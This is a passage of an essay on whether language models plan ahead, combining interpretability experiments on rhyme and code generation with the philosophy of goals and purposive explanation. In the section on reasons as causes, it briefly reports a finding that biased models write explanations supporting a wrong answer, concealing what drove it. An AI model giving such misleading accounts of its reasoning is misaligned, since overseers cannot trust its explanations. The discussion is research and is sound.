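The researchers trace a plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" appears to come before the prompt names the problem, and a language model processing a word can't use information from later words. If so, the feature can't have been a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it made the model write a different program. The feature may respond to several unrelated things, a problem the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in their results.

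Nainani and colleagues also ran the tasks on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the minus sign features were suppressed, it wrote the right one. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. There were few tasks, though, and the planned ones may have been harder.

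### How a line reaches its rhyme

In a couplet, the target word may be a whole line away. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models complete them. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. One of its couplets was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The researchers found little sign of a plan when the model began the second line. About halfway through, features for the approaching end of a line became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line, which brought features for the "-ayed" sound into the second. Those features eventually produced "laid". Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had active features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it started its second line.

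Interventions supported this account. Boosting the features for the approaching end of a line made most of the models rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing these features cut the rate of rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, even though the researchers had used only couplets the models normally rhymed.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different one. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the models had also chosen the earlier words in the line to lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to produce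 the new rhyme from either line. They conclude that the models plan forward to the rhyme but do little backward planning.

Maar and colleagues, whose models also included Qwen3, reached a more positive conclusion. Using ten rhyme sounds, they steered each model from one sound towards another at a single token near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

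Next, they removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had each model fill in the missing word. For ordinary couplets, every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance. For steered couplets, the models produced the new rhyme at about the same rate. The words in the middle of the line had therefore changed to suit the new rhyme.

The two tests give the model different amounts of information about the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model already had information about the required sound and could often find a suitable word for either line. Maar and colleagues removed that information, which left the second line as the only clue. A line that is only slightly shaped to fit its rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test but make no visible difference in Hanna and Ameisen's.

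Another result from Hanna and Ameisen suggests that the preparation was slight. They removed the last word from lines the models had written under steering, then had the models complete the lines without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so even a line written for a new rhyme could often still end with the old one.

Much of the preparation may also be confined to the last few words. In the steered line about the bird, "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light", but "Soaring above" doesn't. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that could support this short-range planning, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes produced fitting phrases, such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made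 sense and adapted the words before it to fit.

Maar and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in Gemma2 9B. They steered the model, saved the outputs of two attention heads, and copied those outputs into a run without steering. In four couplets, this recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The two heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the next word only near the end of the second line. On this evidence, the two teams disagree more about whether adjusting a short phrase to fit a rhyme is enough to count as backward planning than about what the models do.

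### The line break in open models

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the interventions that changed the rhyme were made at the line break. Ma and Rui examined this position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70B parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the upcoming rhyme word clearly better from the line break than from the first word of the second line.

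The researchers then copied activations from couplets with a different rhyme into each model, a method called patching. In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of cases at the best layer. In the other 13 models, patching there had almost no effect. Patching at the last word of the first line worked in nearly all of them.

Gemma-3-27B appears to move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing the activation at the last word changes the rhyme until about layer 30. After that, it has little effect, and changing the activation at the line break changes the rhyme instead. The researchers changed the activation only at the last word and saved the resulting outputs of five attention heads at the line break. Copying just those outputs into an ordinary run redirected the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole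 activation. These estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs.

Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Gemma3 27B could plan using either the line break or the last word. It still planned well when they blocked its attention to one of them, and did badly only when they blocked both.

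In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with cross-layer transcoders, the tool used in the Haiku study. The paper's first version reported that the finding about a single planning site held in both models. In one four-line example, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing features for the "-out" sound and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only at the final token of the prompt.

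In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin explains that the site in these experiments was the final token and that the line break has no causal effect in either model. The final token comes just before the rhyme word, so a feature that simply promotes "around" as the next word should work best there.

In a September follow-up, Jacopin tested an intervention at the line break on 444 pairs and 8,640 newly written lines. It almost completely controlled the next word, but its effect had disappeared six words later, and it didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin concludes that these models choose the rhyme when they write it. The paper describes the Haiku result as "not recovered" rather than refuted, because a plan might exist in a form that the transcoder features miss.

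| Study | Models | Position | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the prompt | Suppress or boost features for the coming noun | Planning for "an" and "is", most reliable at 14B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Swap rhyme features and compare the second lines | The larger models' rhyme changes, but the line prepares little for it |
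| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of the first line | Steer, then restore the last word without the first line | Planning in every model |
| Maar and colleagues | The same 23 models | Line break | Steer towards a new rhyme | Strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Line break | Copy in activations from another rhyme | Causal role only in Gemma-3-27B |
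| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Line break | Suppress one rhyme and inject another | No effect on the rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any position before the target | Suppress features for a later token | Improvises the couplet; plans in 13 of 60 coding tasks |

### A plan, or a memory of the last word

Interventions at the last word of the first line worked in the widest range of models, but they give the weakest evidence of a plan, because changing the activation there may only amount to changing the input word.

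An example from Ma and Rui fits this reading. The first line was "She wandered home alone into the dark", and the researchers replaced its first-layer activation with the one from a version that ended in "night". The model wrote "and then she saw a strange and eerie light". At the first layer, the activation contains little more than the identity of the word. The model did what any rhyming model would do after reading "night", so the result is not evidence that the changed activation was a plan for "light". Four of the five successful examples they print come from the first three layers.

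The steering vectors have the same ambiguity. Maar and colleagues built them by comparing lines that end in one sound with lines that end in another, so the vectors contain information about how the last word sounded. When applied at that word, the vectors typically worked best in the lower layers. Jacopin applied similar vectors at the final token of the prompt, well after the rhyme word, and never got the target word. The difference in position may explain why only Maar and colleagues succeeded.

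This reading can also explain why the regeneration test succeeds. A model might learn that lines following "brick" tend to lead to "trick", and that lines following "pain" tend to lead to "rain". Steering from "brick" towards "pain" would then change the whole second line so that it leads up to the new rhyme. But each word could come from a learned association with the sound of the first line, without any state representing the rhyme word in advance.

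A useful control would be to replace the last word in the prompt itself. If steering produced the same kind of lines as this edit, that result would show where the model stores the sound of the first line but give no further evidence of a plan.

The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. But the five heads in Gemma-3-27B bring information there from the last word, so it could hold a copy of the old sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of an "-ight" couplet, but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. We would expect this pattern from either a plan for a rhyme or a memory that the model keeps only while it is useful.

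Another approach is to change the target word but keep the rhyme sound. Both "night" and "light" rhyme with "tight", so a memory of "tight" can't explain a switch between them. Maar and colleagues tried this by steering models at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They computed the steering vectors from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so steering may also have changed the topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" is still the clearest case of a state for a particular rhyme word.

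A similar doubt applies to the questions about elephants and whales. The steering may have made the model treat the question as being about a different animal, which would change both the article and the noun. The doubt is weaker for the "accountant" experiment, because Hanna and Ameisen intervened on features for the word itself, which wasn't in the prompt. The choice of "an" depends on which word is coming, since "bookkeeper" would fit the person the sentence describes equally well and take "a". This counts against the objection that the features represent that person rather than the word.

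### How much depends on size

Larger models generally do better on these tests. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at using a coming noun to choose "an", and steering could change the rhyme at smaller sizes than those at which much sign of backward planning appeared. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in models from 1B parameters upwards, with stronger effects in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. They suggest that planning for a specific word, rather than a sound, may require a larger model than any they tested.

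Size alone does not explain where the models keep the information. Ma and Rui also patched every layer at the line break at once, which redirected the rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, none in the 12B version, and only 2% in the much larger 70B Llama model. Gemma2 9B responded to steering at the line break, even though the larger 12B model did not respond to patching there. Differences in design or training must matter too, but these studies don't identify which ones.

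Jacopin proposed that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, rhyme words appeared partway through the network and persisted to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, they appeared and then faded. But the two models also differ in training data and design, and Jacopin now treats the idea as a hypothesis.

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often today's strongest models plan.

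There is some evidence that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, writes toward a target word. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 Anthropic report, describes a method for turning activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. When Anthropic applied the method to Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the descriptions indicated that the model had planned in advance to end on "rabbit".

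These descriptions alone can't show whether Opus 4.6 uses "rabbit" to choose the words that come before it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the copy that writes the descriptions is itself a capable language model, so it might recover the sound of the first line from the activation and supply a likely rhyme of its own. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that, in decoding generally, a future option may be readable because the model has worked it out or because the decoder has learned to reconstruct it from other information.

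## How a goal can explain what happens before it

Suppose someone asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "like" in the carrot couplet, and we answer that it was heading for "rabbit". This explains a word by another word that came three places later. An old argument holds that no answer of this kind can be right:

1. An explanation by a goal cites an outcome that comes later than the thing it explains.
2. Whatever explains an event is among the causes of that event.
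3. A cause never comes after its effect.
4. So a goal can't explain anything that happens before it.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep the explanation has to reject a premise. The least attractive one to reject is that causes come before their effects. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says that some philosophers think backward causation is possible but few think it actually happens. Nothing in a neural network requires it. The remaining options are to deny that a goal explanation really cites a later outcome, or to accept that things other than causes can explain.

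In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas raised an objection to his own view: a cause comes first and an end comes last, so an end can't be a cause (Pasnau 2001, *Ancient and Medieval Theories of Intentionality*). Spinoza gave the objection its best-known form in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that the doctrine of ends "turns Nature completely upside down". If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, and his death was the goal of the fall, then an effect of the fall has become its cause.

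*Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) connects the modern version of this question with physics and chemistry, which explain things by chains of causes that run from past to present. A network's computation also runs this way.

### Goals that never come about

A second difficulty, separate from the direction of time, is that the goal may not exist. People dig for treasure that isn't there and wait for friends who have forgotten to come. If we explain the digging by the treasure, we cite something that doesn't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this point in the 1950s, and philosophers call it the problem of the missing goal.

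Pruss (2015), in *Final causation*, imagines that something does F in order to produce B, but after F has happened, something else prevents B. The interference comes too late to make F any harder to explain. But B never happens, so B can't explain F. Even if backward causation were possible, it wouldn't help here, because there is no future B to cause F.

Pruss also argues, more tentatively, that explanations cite particular things and events, while a purpose usually concerns a kind of thing. Someone who goes out for milk isn't after one particular carton. In the same way, when Haiku reached the line break, there was no particular "rabbit" at the end of the next line to aim at, and any "rabbit" there would have done.

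Tugby draws on cases where the goal is never reached. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if it never does, there is no future cutting that could influence the knife. Claims about its function must therefore be at least partly about the knife as it is now, and in particular about what it can do. Pruss and Tugby reach different conclusions, but both arguments require the explanation to rest on something that exists whether or not the goal is reached. When someone digs for treasure, the obvious candidate is the person's idea of the treasure.

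### First in thought, last to happen

Aquinas wrote that an end may be the last thing to happen, but that it "comes first in the agent's thoughts". On the simplest reading, when someone digs for treasure, a thought about the treasure causes the digging, not the treasure itself. The thought comes before the digging, and it exists even if the treasure doesn't. So a goal explanation cites an earlier representation of an outcome rather than the later outcome itself.

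Pasnau thinks Aquinas meant something stronger, similar to the view of the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who held that an end can exist in the mind as well as in reality, and that it is a cause only as it exists in the mind. If you leave the house to meet a friend, the meeting as you conceive it causes you to leave, and so helps to cause its own existence. Duns Scotus used a similar idea to resolve a dilemma. An end that already exists is no longer something to achieve, but an end that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Scotus replied that the end exists in thought but not yet in the world.

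We can explain the network experiments without this stronger doctrine. The "rabbit" features are numbers at the line break, and the word "rabbit" is a token that the software adds to the text several steps later. The experiments show that the numbers have effects, which is enough to answer the objection about reverse causation. They give us no reason to think the later word was already present at the line break.

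*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews three modern versions of the simpler reply, which differ in what has to exist beforehand. Ernest Nagel used the term "intentional view" for the theory that behaviour has a goal when an agent's intention to reach that goal causes the behaviour. Nagel saw that this theory avoids reverse causation, but he rejected it as a general account because we also attribute goals to simple organisms, parts of organisms and machines, none of which have intentions. He preferred to define goal-directedness by how a system behaves when its circumstances change.

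Andrew Woodfield tried to save the intentional view by extending it. He argued that our core idea of having a goal involves wanting something, and that our broader idea covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably similar to wanting. Nagel replied that a tadpole turns into a frog without any such state, since the genes that control its growth are nothing like a desire. Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole.

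Haiku's "rabbit" state resembles wanting more than the tadpole's genes do. It represents one of several available outcomes, and when researchers replace it with a state for "green", the model writes a different line that often suits the new word. The resemblance is still incomplete, because an expectation can also represent one of several outcomes.

The biologist Ernst Mayr required less, counting a process as goal-directed if an evolved program guides it and encodes its endpoint. A salmon's genetic program exists before it sets off for the stream where it hatched, so the salmon's arrival there doesn't have to cause the earlier journey. Nagel objected that this definition is too broad, because the knee reflex is also programmed and nobody thinks it has a goal. He also objected that we can't observe the program, so we must identify goal-directed processes some other way. Okasha answers that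 how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed.

Nagel's example of the knee reflex also applies to networks. A trained network's weights are the closest thing it has to a program, since they exist before each run and control everything it does. They produce both the "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" and the "like" in the couplet, although only "like" seems to depend on a later word. Having a program removes the worry about reverse causation, but it doesn't show which steps a system takes for the sake of later ones. Mayr had a separate category, "purposive behavior", for cases in which an organism represents a goal and acts to reach it.

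The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a model of itself or its surroundings and changes its state now according to what the model predicts for a later time. Leela, the chess network, fits this definition better than Haiku does. Some of its attention heads trace where a rook on h4 could go before any rook has reached h4, and this affects the move Leela makes now. Haiku's "rabbit" features stand for a later word, but nobody has shown that they are part of a model that predicts what would follow from writing that word. Rosen's definition also covers outcomes that a system avoids, so anticipating an outcome isn't the same as having it as a goal.

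### A line that misses its word

One test on Haiku comes close to the situation Pruss describes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features but kept the words up to "starving", the model usually ended the line with "habit".

The line "His hunger was like a starving habit" contains the word "like" because a state that stood for "rabbit" was active when the model first wrote "like". The word "rabbit" itself can't be the reason, because it doesn't appear in the line. "Habit" isn't the reason either, because when the model could choose the words leading up to "habit", it wrote "a powerful".

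The explanation of "like" doesn't change, even though the model reached "rabbit" in its original run and the researchers supplied the words up to "starving" in the second. Whatever caused "like" had already done so by the time the model wrote "starving", and nothing that happened at the end of the line could change that.

In another poem, the model was free to write the whole line. With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare". If the goal was the word "rabbit", the model didn't reach it, but the injected state is still the obvious explanation for "timid".

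The reply also requires that the representation help cause the steps before the outcome, a condition that Aquinas's phrase leaves out. In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, any information about the rhyme present at the line break doesn't seem to meet that condition.

### Whether the reply explains purpose away

Some philosophers would say that this answers the objection by giving up teleology. Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, argues that a final cause, in the original sense, is the end itself, which directs the steps that lead to it, rather than an intention or plan that precedes the action. If that is what teleology means, then an explanation that replaces the end with an earlier representation is not teleological, even if it is still called that.

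Spinoza may have gone further. Pasnau reports that, on the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's reading, Spinoza held that not even our present thoughts about the future can explain what we do. This might also apply to a network. The "rabbit" state affects later layers through its numbers, and the network's arithmetic would come out the same whatever those numbers stood for. An eliminativist could conclude that the numbers explain the line and that "rabbit" is only our label for them.

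But it is hard to see how an end that never exists could direct behaviour. A later "rabbit" did not make the model write "timid" before "hare", because no "rabbit" followed. The same is true of the person who digs in the wrong place, so if purpose required the end itself to cause the behaviour, much ordinary human behaviour would have no purpose. Poręba's own general definition is less demanding. He defines purposive action as orderly behaviour that we can explain causally by earlier mental activity that represents a future state of affairs. He acknowledges that this seems to involve only forward causation, and he argues that we must either take backward causation seriously or rethink what concepts are.

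Bennett's version of the objection needs a different answer. The network's arithmetic makes no reference to rabbits, but the label isn't arbitrary, because it lets us predict what will happen when we change the numbers. Researchers who knew only that a certain direction stood for "green" could expect that adding it would produce lines ending in that word. They could not have predicted this from a list of the multiplications in the original run.

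Tugby says that on Nagel's approach the world is teleological only "with a small 't'". We may talk about goals, but we could in principle say the same things in purely mechanical terms. This is a reduction, but reducing something doesn't usually show that it is unreal. Chemists, for example, didn't show that water is unreal when they found that it is H₂O. On this approach, no extra force pulls the line towards its rhyme, and nobody studying these networks has proposed one.

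### Reasons as causes

Donald Davidson's work suggests how to reduce purpose to causation without eliminating it. People often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. Suppose a woman takes a job that pays well and is close to her mother's house. Both facts would justify the choice, but she may have taken the job only for the money. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that only causation can account for the difference between a reason someone merely has and the reason they act on, which is the one that makes them act.

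Haiku was in a similar position at the line break, where features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so we can't tell from the rhyme which one the model was writing towards. Suppressing "rabbit" removed "like" from the line, which shows that the model was writing towards "rabbit". A complete test would also suppress "habit" on its own and check that "like" stayed.

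Davidson's distinction matters even more when a model writes out its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues found that when researchers bias a language model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that supports that answer. Maar and colleagues, who cite this finding, infer that the model must have been entertaining the answer before it wrote the explanation. The answer at the end helps to explain the reasoning before it, because the model was already biased towards that answer, but someone who read only the text would think the reasoning led to the answer. To find this out, one has to remove the bias and see whether the answer changes.

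On this view, "the model wrote 'like' for the sake of 'rabbit'" means that a state representing "rabbit" caused "like" in the right way. That claim can be true while the same claim about "habit" is false, even though the model could have ended the line with "habit". Reducing purposes to causes therefore doesn't make them unreal, because if purposes were unreal, neither claim would be any better than the other.

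### Causes that work in the wrong way

The difficulty lies in the words "in the right way". Davidson gave the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the result he wanted, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson conceded that he couldn't say what the right kind of chain would be.

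*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* contains a possible example of deviance. Steering the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme often produced that rhyme and also changed the words before it. But the changed words could often still lead to the old rhyme, so they seem mostly to have been a side effect of the steering, which produced the new rhyme in some other way.

The comparison with the climber is inexact, because his loosened grip brought about what he wanted, while the new words did little to bring about the rhyme. Maar and colleagues require the earlier words to make the target more likely, which excludes the Qwen3 case but not causal chains closer to the climber's.

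Haiku wrote the line "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit" about boxes of books after researchers injected "rabbit". If the injected features only made rabbit-related words more likely, the model would have written "hop and bounce" because of that association, and those words would have made "rabbit" a more natural ending. A representation of the outcome would have caused the earlier words, and those words would have helped to produce the outcome. But the model would not have written them because they led to it, just as the climber didn't loosen his grip because it would free him of the weight.

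Choosing "an" before "accountant" is harder to explain in this way, since "an" has nothing to do with accountancy. It is connected to "accountant" only because it is the form used before a vowel sound. If the features for "accountant" promote "an" and those for "bookkeeper" do not, the model is choosing the earlier word by the same property that makes it a suitable step. This small example rules out one kind of deviance better than the more striking line about hopping pages does.

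In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that we should stop trying to repair the causal theory and start instead from control, an idea he takes from Harry Frankfurt. The climber doesn't control his hands as they slip. Frankfurt's notion of guidance also applies to creatures we wouldn't credit with elaborate reasons. In his example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs to get from one place to another.

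The Sokoban networks show something like guidance when they reroute a box around a new wall or replace an inferior plan that researchers imposed. Haiku did nothing comparable when an injected word didn't rhyme.

Di Nucci offers guidance as an alternative to the causal theory, but in the Sokoban network the corrections are causal, since some come from negative values that spread back from a dead end. A defender of Davidson could therefore use guidance to specify the right kind of causal chain, at least in this network. It is much less certain that the same answer works for people, since nobody can trace a person's decisions in this way.

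### Goals that explain without being causes

Scott Sehon and Fred Schueler think it is a mistake to look for the right kind of cause. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Sehon gives the example of a girl named Josephine who goes upstairs to get her shoes. We explain what she did by citing her goal, and we needn't mention any earlier state of her mind. If we do mention her desire for the shoes, we do so mainly to identify that goal. Sehon and Schueler therefore reject the premise that whatever explains an event must be among its causes. If they are right, we can reject the reverse causation argument without relying on Aquinas.

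The best argument for this view comes from deviant causal chains. If philosophers can describe the right kind of chain only by saying that the agent did something because it would lead to the goal, their definition still relies on the idea of purpose it was supposed to remove. The account of "an" above may have the same problem, since it required the model to choose the word because of the property that made it suitable.

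But researchers can describe that case without the idea of purpose. They can replace the features for one noun with those for another, record which article follows, and check whether it fits the sound of the new noun. Someone who knew nothing about purposes could run the test and understand the result.

Sehon also uses hypothetical cases to decide what behaviour is for. If he blushes at an embarrassing story, the blush isn't goal-directed, even if a red face happens to suit him, because he would have blushed anyway. Walden, in *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's earlier book, gives the two conditions behind this test: the agent would not have acted as it did without the goal, and if the goal had required some other action, the agent would have done that instead.

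Haiku roughly meets the first condition, since suppressing "rabbit" removed "like". The evidence on the second is mixed. When researchers injected "rabbit" into different poems, the model led up to it with "the path of a lone white" in one and "hop and bounce like a" in another. But it also wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit", in which "loved to chat" does little to prepare for the word. The Sokoban network meets the second condition more clearly, because it changed its route when a new wall made that necessary.

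Walden suspects that these explanations are really causal ones. Once we know that Telemachus wanted to find his father, it adds little to say that finding his father was his goal. Walden also questions the second condition, because hearing that Telemachus would have gone anywhere doesn't help explain why he went to Sparta. This criticism seems weaker to me, since knowing that a system would have taken another route tells us a lot about how it came to take this one.

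A more serious problem is what makes the conditions true. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Sehon's later book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, imagines that Joe turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out. That suggests the cat was his target, but he may still have been trying to annoy his wife on this occasion. The reviewer concludes that what Joe would have done depends on his reasons, so it can't determine what those reasons are. Sehon answers that facts about goals are basic and don't need anything else to make them true.

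The review also discusses Alfred Mele's example of Norm, who intends to climb a ladder to fetch his hat. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and move his body up the ladder with electrical signals. They will stop if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Norm's movements fit his goals perfectly, but Mele holds that he isn't acting. Sehon says he is, because we would hold him responsible if he had been about to shoot someone. The reviewer replies that we would hold him responsible only if we already believed he had acted.

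For a similar case with a language model, suppose a program detected Haiku's "rabbit" state, blocked the model's own output and had a second model write a line that led up to "rabbit". The text would depend on Haiku's state, and if the poem had called for different words, the second model would have supplied them. Both of Sehon's conditions would hold, but Haiku wouldn't have written the line. To say what had gone wrong, we would have to describe the causal route from the state to the words, so the view that avoids causes also has a problem with deviance.

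Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate. The causal side can't define deviance in causal terms, and the teleological side has trouble with hypothetical situations. Networks leave more room for progress, because researchers can rerun the same network with one state changed and see what it would have done. They can also trace how that state had its effect. I think this favours a causal account for networks, though not Davidson's simplest version, which would wrongly count the climber as acting for a purpose.

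It doesn't show that Sehon is wrong about people. Part of his case draws on neural networks. He has argued that if some neural network models of the mind are right, no separate inner state corresponds to each belief or desire, but we would still be right to explain people's actions by their reasons. In Haiku, researchers did find a state that they could change separately, since suppressing the "rabbit" features barely affected those for "habit". But Sehon claims that ordinary explanations would still be correct even if nobody ever found such states in a brain. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, takes a position in between, arguing that many everyday explanations of behaviour are causal, but in a different sense from explanations in physical science.

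Sehon and Schueler also require more than a goal that guides behaviour. Sehon requires the goal to have some value for the agent, and says that being an agent takes a complex set of goals, in other words a life. Ending a line on "rabbit" has no obvious value for Haiku. In *Reasons and purposes*, Schueler (2003) centres his account on practical deliberation, in which people evaluate the reasons they accept. On his view, a causal story about beliefs and desires leaves out both this evaluation and the purpose.

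These conditions are demanding, and they may not apply to everything that has a purpose. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) argues that some purposive actions happen without any awareness of reasons, while others happen because the agent is aware of reasons, and that the two kinds need different explanations. The actions of Frankfurt's spider would be of the first kind, and so would Haiku's, if they are purposive at all.

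## Whether the represented outcome is a prediction or an aim

Expecting rain tomorrow may lead someone to pack an umbrella, but they aren't trying to make it rain. A state can therefore represent a later outcome and have effects without giving anything a purpose. According to anticipatory teleology, a process has a goal when an earlier representation of that goal guides it. For this account to work, the state must represent the outcome as something to bring about.

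Both conditions are open to doubt in a language model. Haiku's "rabbit" features may stand for a topic or a sound rather than for a word the model is going to write. Even if they stand for that word, they may only predict it.

### What the "rabbit" features stand for

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the features for "accountant" appear to simply represent the word, whether or not a model is planning to write it, and that the same was true of the planned words in Haiku. So we can't tell from the label "rabbit" what the features stand for at the line break.

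To find planning features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the end of the prompt and met one of two conditions. Either the feature raised the score of the planned word, or the word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The first condition concerns what a feature does and the second what it responds to, and philosophers' theories of representation disagree about which of these matters.

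Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey these theories and argue that language models satisfy the main conditions of each. Informational theories hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, under suitable background conditions,

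P(p | state) = 1.

How the couplet ends depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, the state at the line break leads to "rabbit" every time. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the same state leads to "rabbit" in only 22% of lines. The activations at the line break are identical in both cases, so it would be strange if they stood for "rabbit" in only one.

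Other theorists only require a state to raise the probability of what it stands for. The "rabbit" features pass this test, since suppressing them made "rabbit" rare as an ending. But suppressing them also made "habit" less common, and the features carry information about the carrot in the first line too. A state can easily carry information about several things, so this test doesn't determine which of them the features stand for.

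Structural theories of representation require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things those states represent. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) suggests in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that language models might represent the real world in this way. He adds that the match must help explain what the states represent, and that we must first rule out more modest interpretations, such as that the states represent only text.

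The Sokoban networks fit this theory well, because their memory has the same layout as the board and a path extends from each square to the next. A single "rabbit" feature has no such layout. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that some representations in language models are purely nominal, meaning that they have no meaningful structural relation to what they stand for. The "rabbit" feature may be one of them.

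Rhyme sounds have more structure. The Qwen3 models represent "-ayed" with some features for the vowel and others for the final "d". A researcher could swap only the vowel features and check whether the model now rhymed on "-ide". If it did, parts of the state would correspond to parts of the sound, and that correspondence would affect what the model wrote. But this would still not show whether the state represented a sound to come or one the model had just read.

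Use-based theories focus on what the rest of the system does with a state. The Jacobian lens suits this approach because it relies on a state's average effect on the model's later output.

If a state stands for the outcome it usually leads to, it can sometimes lead to a different one by mistake. When researchers injected the "rabbit" direction into one poem, the model ended the line with "a timid hare". We can call this an error because the same direction usually leads to "rabbit". If a state stood for whatever it led to each time, this one would have stood for "hare", and no state could ever fail to produce the outcome it stood for.

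However, the average doesn't distinguish an ending from a topic, since both make a word more likely to appear later. To tell them apart, we need to measure the state's effect at a particular place. That evidence was mixed at the line break, but suppressing "rabbit" stopped the line from ending with the word while leaving rabbits as a subject.

The use-based theory gives the most plausible account of this case. The feature itself stands only for "rabbit", and it comes to stand for a future word through how later computations use it at the line break. Similarly, the word "milk" means the same in a recipe and on a shopping list, but only the list is about what to buy.

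What a state represents also limits which steps it can guide. In the Spanish task, where a model had to choose "el" before "pulpo" (octopus), the features that Hanna and Ameisen found responded to the English word. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a state could represent the octopus accurately without helping the model choose between "el" and "la". Similarly, a state for "accountant" can help a model choose "an" only if it is linked to how the English word begins.

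The state with the strongest effect may also not be the best representation of a concept. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which cause a model to perform a task it has seen in examples. Function vectors for the same concept had almost nothing in common when they came from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Other vectors represented the concept more consistently across formats. An experiment that finds the state that drives a line of verse may therefore not have found the model's general representation of the word.

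### Two kinds of list

In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might contain the same words. But if both say "butter" and the man bought margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, while the man's mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing his wife's list.

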